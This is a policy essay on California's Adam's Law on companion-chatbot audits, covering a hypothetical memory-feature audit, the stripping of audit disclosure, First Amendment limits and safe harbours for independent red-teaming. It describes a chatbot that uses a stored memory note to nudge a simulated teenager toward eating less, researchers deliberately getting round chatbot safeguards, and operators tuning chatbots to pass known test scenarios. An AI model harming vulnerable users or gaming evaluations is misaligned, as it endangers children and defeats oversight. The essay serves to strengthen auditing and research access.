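The act requires very large services to assess risks before they deploy features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data about risks in the EU, but it doesn't let them test a product that no one there is using yet. A researcher might argue that internal tests of an unreleased feature help explain a future risk, but the article's wording gives little support for a right to try the feature.

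The timetable is an even bigger obstacle. An operator that finishes a memory feature in March and launches it in May will release it before a regulator completes an 80-day review. Researchers also have to know that a feature exists before they can ask about it. Article 40 could still help them obtain the test records later and see whether the operator had good evidence at launch.

### An eight-week audit of a memory feature

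Suppose an operator wants its companion chatbot to summarise each conversation and use the summaries in later ones. This memory feature will be off by default for children, but parents can turn it on. The operator's own assessment shows an increased risk, so Adam's Law requires an audit before release. The operator agrees to give the auditors more access than the law guarantees.

| Week | Work | Access needed | Does Adam's Law guarantee it? |
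|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the assessment and interview engineers | Records and staff | Necessary documents, but not interviews |
| 2 | Set up and check the test version | Settings and child test accounts | No |
| 3–4 | Simulate a month of visits | High usage limits and a memory switch | No |
| 5 | Find the cause of harmful replies | Stored summaries and filter settings | Not clearly |
| 6 | Examine an earlier trial with adults | Experiment results and logs | Only if "reasonably necessary" |
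| 7 | Test the operator's correction | A new fixed version | No |
| 8 | Write the report and record the version | Digital fingerprints of the files | Not clearly |

In the first week, the auditors learn that the operator tested memory over only three visits. The design document is out of date, so they ask an engineer how the software decides what to remember. They also choose six profiles for their simulated teenagers, including one of a teenager who is gradually eating less. The operator doesn't see the profiles.

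In the second week, the auditors confirm that switching memory off stops the chatbot from using old summaries, and that test accounts get the same safeguards as real children's accounts. They also check that they can move the date forward. Otherwise, a month of visits would take until the end of week six, leaving no time to test a correction.

During weeks three and four, the auditors simulate 300 teenagers, half with the chatbot's memory on and half with it off. They measure how many receive at least one harmful reply in the last seven visits. With memory on, 30 of 150 do (20%), compared with 12 of 150 (8%) with it off. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

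The auditors then read the stored summaries. One of them contains "enjoys planning smaller meals and likes encouragement", and the chatbot has been using it to start conversations about eating less. When the auditors delete that line and repeat the visit, the chatbot stops raising the subject. To do this, they need access to the memory software but not to the model's weights.

In week six, the auditors turn to an earlier trial with 40,000 adults. In its report on the trial, the company emphasises that users who had the memory feature returned more often. The full results show that these users were also more active between midnight and 4 a.m. An analyst says in an interview that managers considered this finding but had no agreed limit for late-night use. The auditors use a classifier to search the trial's logs for conversations about eating and self-harm, and two of them read 200 of these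 conversations in a secure room to check the classifier's labels. This shows them how the feature behaves with real adult users, but not how children would respond.

The operator changes the software so it no longer stores information about eating or self-harm, except what it needs for safety. In week seven, the auditors test the new version with new scenarios, so the operator can't pass by fixing only the replies to the old ones. This time, 14 of 150 simulated teenagers receive a harmful reply with memory on, compared with 12 of 150 with it off.

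The correction has clearly helped, but the auditors can't report that memory adds no risk. With groups of this size, the results are consistent with both no increase and an increase of almost 8 percentage points. Testing four times as many simulated teenagers would roughly halve the uncertainty. Whether the auditors can do that before launch depends on usage limits and time.

In the final week, the operator can correct factual errors in the draft report but can't change its conclusions. The auditors list what they saw and what the operator withheld. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need this information to judge the results. The auditors also record the fingerprints of the corrected chatbot so that they can compare it with the version the operator releases.

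Such an audit would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that their most basic kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. Their estimate is for audits of leading AI developers, so checking a single feature might cost less. An operator could also reuse the test accounts, memory switch and secure room when its next update is audited.

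## Secrecy, publication and legal protection for researchers

Under Adam's Law, an auditor gives the child safety audit report to the operator. The state and the public receive summaries that the operator writes, and independent researchers have no special right to see more. Earlier versions of the bill were much more open.

### How researchers lost access to California's audits

California legislators first tried to require outside audits of companion chatbots in 2025 with SB 243. The Assembly then removed the requirement, according to a floor analysis of *SB 243* (2025). TechNet, which opposes mandatory audits, says legislators dropped it after companies explained how burdensome the audits would be and how much proprietary information they could expose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes this account.

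In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media revived the idea of audits in a ballot measure. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required independent audits, with the reports submitted to the state. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups opposed it in an open letter against "OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had many loopholes and would be hard to enforce. Industry groups also preferred ordinary legislation, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that ballot measures would have limited the Legislature's role. The sponsors paused their campaign, and legislators used the measure as a starting point for SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.

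An early version of SB 1119 allowed the state to share audit reports with private advocacy groups. The industry coalition said this "creates serious risks for businesses" and could lead to conflicts of interest, according to an April committee analysis reproduced by CalMatters. The committee suggested removing the provision. By the end of April, the bill let the Attorney General share reports only with government agencies, public prosecutors and "qualified researchers".

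The definition of a qualified researcher was loose. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises it as requiring any one of three things: relevant credentials, a legitimate research purpose, or a commitment to research ethics together with the ability to protect the data. A chatbot company's rival might therefore have qualified. Legislators could have solved this by requiring all three.

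They removed researchers from the bill instead. The table compares the last three versions.

| Version | What the Attorney General gets | What researchers get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2026 (analysed on 1 July) | Every full report | Reports under confidentiality terms, and anonymised audit data | An annual report by the Attorney General |
| 17 August 2026 | Every full report | Specific information from reports, on the Attorney General's conditions | Every full report, with redactions |
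| 28 August 2026 (enacted) | The operator's summary, and the full report only "for cause" and with redactions | No special access | The operator's high-level summary |

For eleven days in August, the bill included a requirement that operators post their full audit reports online, with trade secrets and users' personal information removed. Legislators deleted that requirement on 28 August, and the Assembly passed the final version by 69 votes to 4 on 31 August.

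The same amendments removed other sources of information. Operators no longer have to tell the Attorney General when they learn that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed. They also no longer have to publish summaries of the safety incidents that people report to them, or the number of reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### Who asked for the change

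The official analyses do not identify who asked for the 28 August cuts. The final analyses mention only that amendments "modify" the audits. The law's stated reason for keeping reports confidential is to protect the "proprietary information of companies subject to an audit".

That reason closely matches TechNet's objection. The group had complained that sending audit reports to the Attorney General would force companies to disclose proprietary information to the government, even if the state kept the reports confidential. It is reasonable to suspect that industry pressure played a part, but the public record doesn't prove it. If the amendments were a concession, they did not win over the main trade groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which were still listed as opponents on the day of the vote.

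Legislators had already dropped the annual public report by 17 August, and cost may better explain that decision. The Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) of "major" yearly costs to the Attorney General. The report would have summarised every audit, counted common failings, identified new risks and described safeguards that worked. Without it, anyone who wants to compare companies will have to collect summaries from their websites, and the law does not require those summaries to follow a common format.

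### What the state and the public will still see

Within 30 business days of receiving an audit report, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary. The summary must cover the auditor's findings on the operator's policies, safety measures and internal controls, and on any "material deviations" from the law. One of the operator's officers must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator must also post a high-level summary on its website.

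If the eight-week audit of a memory feature described earlier had taken place under these rules, the operator's public summary could truthfully say that the auditors examined the feature and confirmed that a correction greatly reduced harmful replies. A parent deciding whether to turn memory on would not learn that the auditors could not rule out a remaining risk.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define. If the best evidence of cause is in the report itself, the Attorney General may be unable to show cause without first seeing it. Cause could also come from an honest summary, which would reveal serious deviations, or from public complaints about companion chatbots, which the Attorney General must set up a way to receive by 1 January 2028. If the summary was misleading and nobody complained, the Attorney General would probably lack cause.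 The Attorney General also has general powers to subpoena documents during an investigation, but needs some reason to begin one.

Other prosecutors may have more difficulty. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce Adam's Law, but only the Attorney General can request the report under it. The August version explicitly allowed the Attorney General to pass information to these other prosecutors, but the final text says only that confidentiality does not prevent the Attorney General from using a report for enforcement.

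The one option left to journalists and researchers may be to request the operators' summaries from the Attorney General under California's public records law, which lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds unless an exemption applies. The confidentiality clause covers an audit report submitted to the Attorney General but does not mention the operator's summary. These summaries should be more detailed than the ones on operators' websites. The Attorney General might still refuse on other grounds, such as an open investigation.

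SB 243 also requires operators to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the figures. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the chatbot is good at recognising distress, so the figures will be hard to interpret without test results.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the evaluation reports public. Parents could learn from a published report how often the chatbot failed its tests, which even the full report of a California audit might not include.

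### Reasons to keep evidence secret

Companies have a good case for protecting some trade secrets. An audit report might describe how a memory system selects what to store, and a competitor could copy that method. But a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a chatbot from a rate of harmful replies. An operator might still call a bad result a trade secret because customers would leave if they knew about it. Legislators could prevent that argument by stating that safety test results are never trade secrets.

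Publishing a test can also create security risks. If a report quotes the exact wording that gets a chatbot to explain suicide methods, other people can use it before the operator fixes the fault. Publishing the scenarios also lets operators train their chatbots to pass them. These problems justify delaying publication of the details but not hiding the overall result, since someone who learns that a safeguard fails in 20% of tests still doesn't know how to defeat it.

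User privacy is the best reason for secrecy, but it applies to a small part of most audits. Transcripts of real teenagers' conversations should stay confidential, but this reason doesn't cover transcripts of simulated teenagers, which contain no one's private information.

The hardest objection to answer is that publication discourages companies from keeping honest records. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that making companies publish internal risk analyses "could chill candor and invite litigation", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An engineer who expects an email to be quoted in a newspaper may raise a concern by phone instead, or not at all. If that happens often, a publication rule could reduce the evidence that exists.

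Confidentiality only partly removes a cautious company's reasons to avoid creating damaging records. The public can't see the full audit report, but operators must keep it for years, and a family that sues could ask a court to order its release.

A better solution is to require companies by law to run specified tests and record the results. Even if employees avoid putting their concerns in writing, the company would still have to record those results. Legislators could then give some protection to employees' candid opinions. Similarly, US law generally keeps the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations out of court, but patients' original medical records remain available as evidence.

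### Tiered disclosure

Most of these concerns apply to particular kinds of information, so a law could give different readers different parts of the evidence. This is called tiered disclosure. For a new chatbot feature, it might work as follows:

| Reader | What they would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Rates of harmful replies with and without the feature, the number and type of tests, the version tested, and what the auditor could not examine | At release |
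| Approved researchers | Simulated conversations, scenarios and calculations, under confidentiality terms | Soon after release, or once the operator has fixed any dangerous fault |
| The regulator | The full report, without redactions | Before release |
| The auditor alone | Model weights, source code and real users' conversations | During the audit |

Researchers could recalculate the auditor's results and look for patterns the auditor missed. They would have to keep some details secret but must be free to publish their conclusions. Otherwise, confidentiality terms could prevent them from warning the public about a danger.

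If the operator decides which information belongs in each tier, it has a reason to call everything sensitive. The 17 August version of SB 1119 left redactions to the operator but gave the Attorney General the complete report, so a state lawyer could have compared it with the redacted one. Under the enacted law, the operator can redact even the copy that the Attorney General requests, although it must give a reason for withholding information.

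Tiered disclosure also takes staff time because the state has to check researchers' applications. The slow start of the European Union's scheme shows how long that can take. California could reduce the work by requiring every operator to publish a standard table of results, which researchers could read without applying.

### The constitutional objection to compelled reports

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have used this principle to challenge laws that require them to write reports about risks to users. Courts are usually lenient toward laws that make a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, but much stricter toward laws that make it express an opinion on a disputed subject.

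In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, the Ninth Circuit, considered the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required online businesses to write a report before offering a new service that children were likely to use. They had to assess whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, among other risks, and plan how to reduce those risks.

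The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions on what content might harm children and pressed them to restrict that content on the state's behalf. Keeping the reports confidential did not change this conclusion, because the First Amendment can protect a company from having to speak even when only the government will read the reports. In March 2025 a district judge temporarily blocked the whole act, and California appealed.

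*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided by the same court in September 2024, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General whether and how their content rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that this requirement probably compelled companies to take positions on controversial political questions. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

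Later rulings suggest that courts can still uphold some reporting requirements despite these cases. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about price increases, including the reasons for them. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, which receives less protection. It also rejected the industry's general claim that the law unconstitutionally took companies' trade secrets.

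In November 2025 the court temporarily stopped California from enforcing a law that requires large companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. It did not block a related law that requires them to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, but the result is consistent with the idea that a requirement to disclose measurements is easier to defend than a requirement to make statements about risk.

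Applied to chatbots, these cases suggest the following order, from the least exposed disclosures to the most:

- **Facts about use and incidents**, such as the number of crisis referrals or whether memory is on by default.
- **Results of a specified test**, such as "the chatbot gave a hotline number in 198 of 200 conversations". A company could object to the choice of test, but the result is still a fact about its product.
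- **Judgements about psychological harm**, such as whether a persona is likely to cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child".
- **Definitions of controversial content**, such as which political or sexual topics are unsuitable for teenagers.

The risk assessment in Adam's Law falls between the second and third groups. The June version required operators to assess the likelihood of each covered harm. The enacted text requires a summary of "any evaluation" of those harms and a description of the methods, which sounds more factual. But operators must also reduce the child safety risks they identify, and some of those risks come from what the chatbot says. A company could argue that this forces it to judge and restrict speech, as in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

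California could reply that a chatbot is the operator's own product, whereas the earlier law also covered content that other people posted. The assessment also includes features that are not messages, such as memory and notifications. The distinction is reasonable, but no appeals court seems to have decided whether it is enough.

Whether chatbot replies are protected speech at all is a separate dispute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a Florida judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled. A ruling that chatbot replies are unprotected would not resolve the objection to compelled reports, because a company's employees write those reports.

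If a court struck down the assessment duty, the law's severability clause would preserve the other duties. Regular audits could continue, but the extra audit before a risky modification would no longer work, because the operator's assessment triggers it. Legislators could reduce this danger by naming specific tests and requiring operators to report the results.

### What researchers risk when they test without permission

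Researchers who can't obtain a company's evidence can still test the public product, but to do this well they often have to break the company's terms of service. For example, a study of how a companion chatbot treats a 14-year-old may require an account with a false age, automated messages, and deliberate attempts to get past safeguards, all of which companies commonly forbid.

An account ban is the most likely consequence, and it can ruin a study of a chatbot's memory. If an operator closes a simulated teenager's account on day 25 of a 30-day test, the researcher loses the history the test depends on and has to start again. Automated systems may also mistake a researcher for someone who really wants harmful material. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been investigating whether its AI image generator reproduced images from copyrighted films.

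Lawsuits are less common but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-misuse law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. Courts have made it harder to use this law against ordinary testers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate one of its main provisions merely by putting information they are allowed to access to a forbidden use. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court decided that researchers would not commit a crime under the act just by breaking websites' terms to study discrimination.

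A researcher who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot difficult questions is unlikely to be guilty of hacking. The risk rises if the researcher opens new accounts after the company has blocked the old ones and sent a warning letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a business had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had taken similar steps.

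Even when computer-misuse law does not apply, a company can sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ won early rulings that it probably did not violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but it later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement.

Federal policy also gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy may not cover research on excessive flattery, which is a safety problem but not clearly a security flaw, and it does not stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a request to let researchers bypass the digital locks that protect copyrighted works in order to study bias and harmful outputs in AI systems. The US Copyright Office, which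 advised on the decision, had concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects people who test a product in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments:

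1. A **legal safe harbour**, under which a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting dangerous faults.
2. A **technical safe harbour**, under which it would not suspend their accounts for this work.

Protecting researchers from account closure is harder to put into practice than protecting them from legal action, because a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone with bad intentions. Both may ask a chatbot the same question about self-harm. Longpre and colleagues proposed that a trusted outside body, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance. At a minimum, companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account they close, with reasons for the decision.

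Advance approval by an outside body protects long studies better than appeals do, because an appeal may succeed only after the account's history has become useless. It is also better than letting the company select researchers. Several AI companies give chosen researchers free credits or special access, but a company can leave out its critics. Appeals would still be necessary, because a journalist or parents' group might have no university to approve their work.

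Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Companies have since adopted parts of it. OpenAI widened its existing promise to security researchers to mention academic work on model safety. In 2024 Anthropic offered rewards for finding ways around its safeguards, focusing on the most dangerous uses, such as weapons. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

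These steps do more for researchers who find clear technical faults than for those who study emotional harm. A researcher who shows that a persona makes lonely teenagers more dependent over six weeks may not have found a "bug" that qualifies under a reward programme. No major chatbot company seems to have adopted both commitments for research of this kind. A voluntary promise has limited value if the company can withdraw it or decide alone who acted in good faith.

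In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues also proposed a system for sharing reports of a flaw with every company it might affect. This would be especially useful for companion apps, many of which rent the same underlying models. A researcher who found that one model encouraged fasting could warn every company whose app uses it, without testing each app.

A tester who checks whether a chatbot will produce sexual images of children might create illegal material, and no promise from the operator can exempt them from criminal law. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers do such checks under strict conditions. A US safe harbour would need a similar rule for these checks, limited to approved organisations, though most tests of companion chatbots do not need one.

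### A right to publish without the company's approval

The attorneys general asked companies to let outsiders test systems before release and publish their findings without permission. A safe harbour that protects only testing would not achieve this, because a company could allow the tests and then use a confidentiality agreement to block publication of the results.

Federal law gives some protection to people who test released products. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 generally voids clauses in standard contracts that stop customers from publishing reviews or assessments. A chatbot company therefore probably can't use its ordinary terms to forbid a user from reporting that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The act doesn't cover separately negotiated agreements, through which researchers usually get access before release. It also doesn't clearly stop a company from banning a user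 for automated testing.

A company can sue researchers over what they publish and leave them with high legal costs even if they win. X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published critical research about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent months defending itself. A small university team might withdraw a paper to avoid a similar lawsuit.

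A workable right to publish would therefore need several rules:

- The company could point out factual errors and ask the researcher to remove personal information or genuine trade secrets, but it could not change or veto the conclusions.
- The researcher would give notice of a dangerous fault and wait for a fixed period, such as 30 days, before publishing details that others could misuse. The period would end automatically, whether or not the company had fixed the fault.
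- If the two sides disagreed about a trade secret, a regulator or another neutral body would decide within days.
- The company could not close accounts, withdraw promised access or sue in response to good-faith findings, and would pay the researcher's legal costs if it sued and lost.
- The researcher would disclose funding and any ties to the company or its competitors.

The company also has a legitimate interest in keeping its plans secret before release. If a researcher tests an unannounced romantic persona in March and the company launches it in May, the researcher could reasonably have to wait until the launch to publish. But the right would be of little use if the company could delay publication until months after the launch.

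A publication rule is harder to design when a company cancels a chatbot persona because of a researcher's results. No user is in danger from that product, and publication would reveal what the company had been planning. But a competitor may be developing a similar persona, and other researchers could learn from the failure. One solution is to let the researcher publish after six months, describing the type of feature and the harm but leaving out the company's name and technical details. Without these limits, companies might have less reason to invite outsiders in early, when their findings are most likely to prevent a harmful release.
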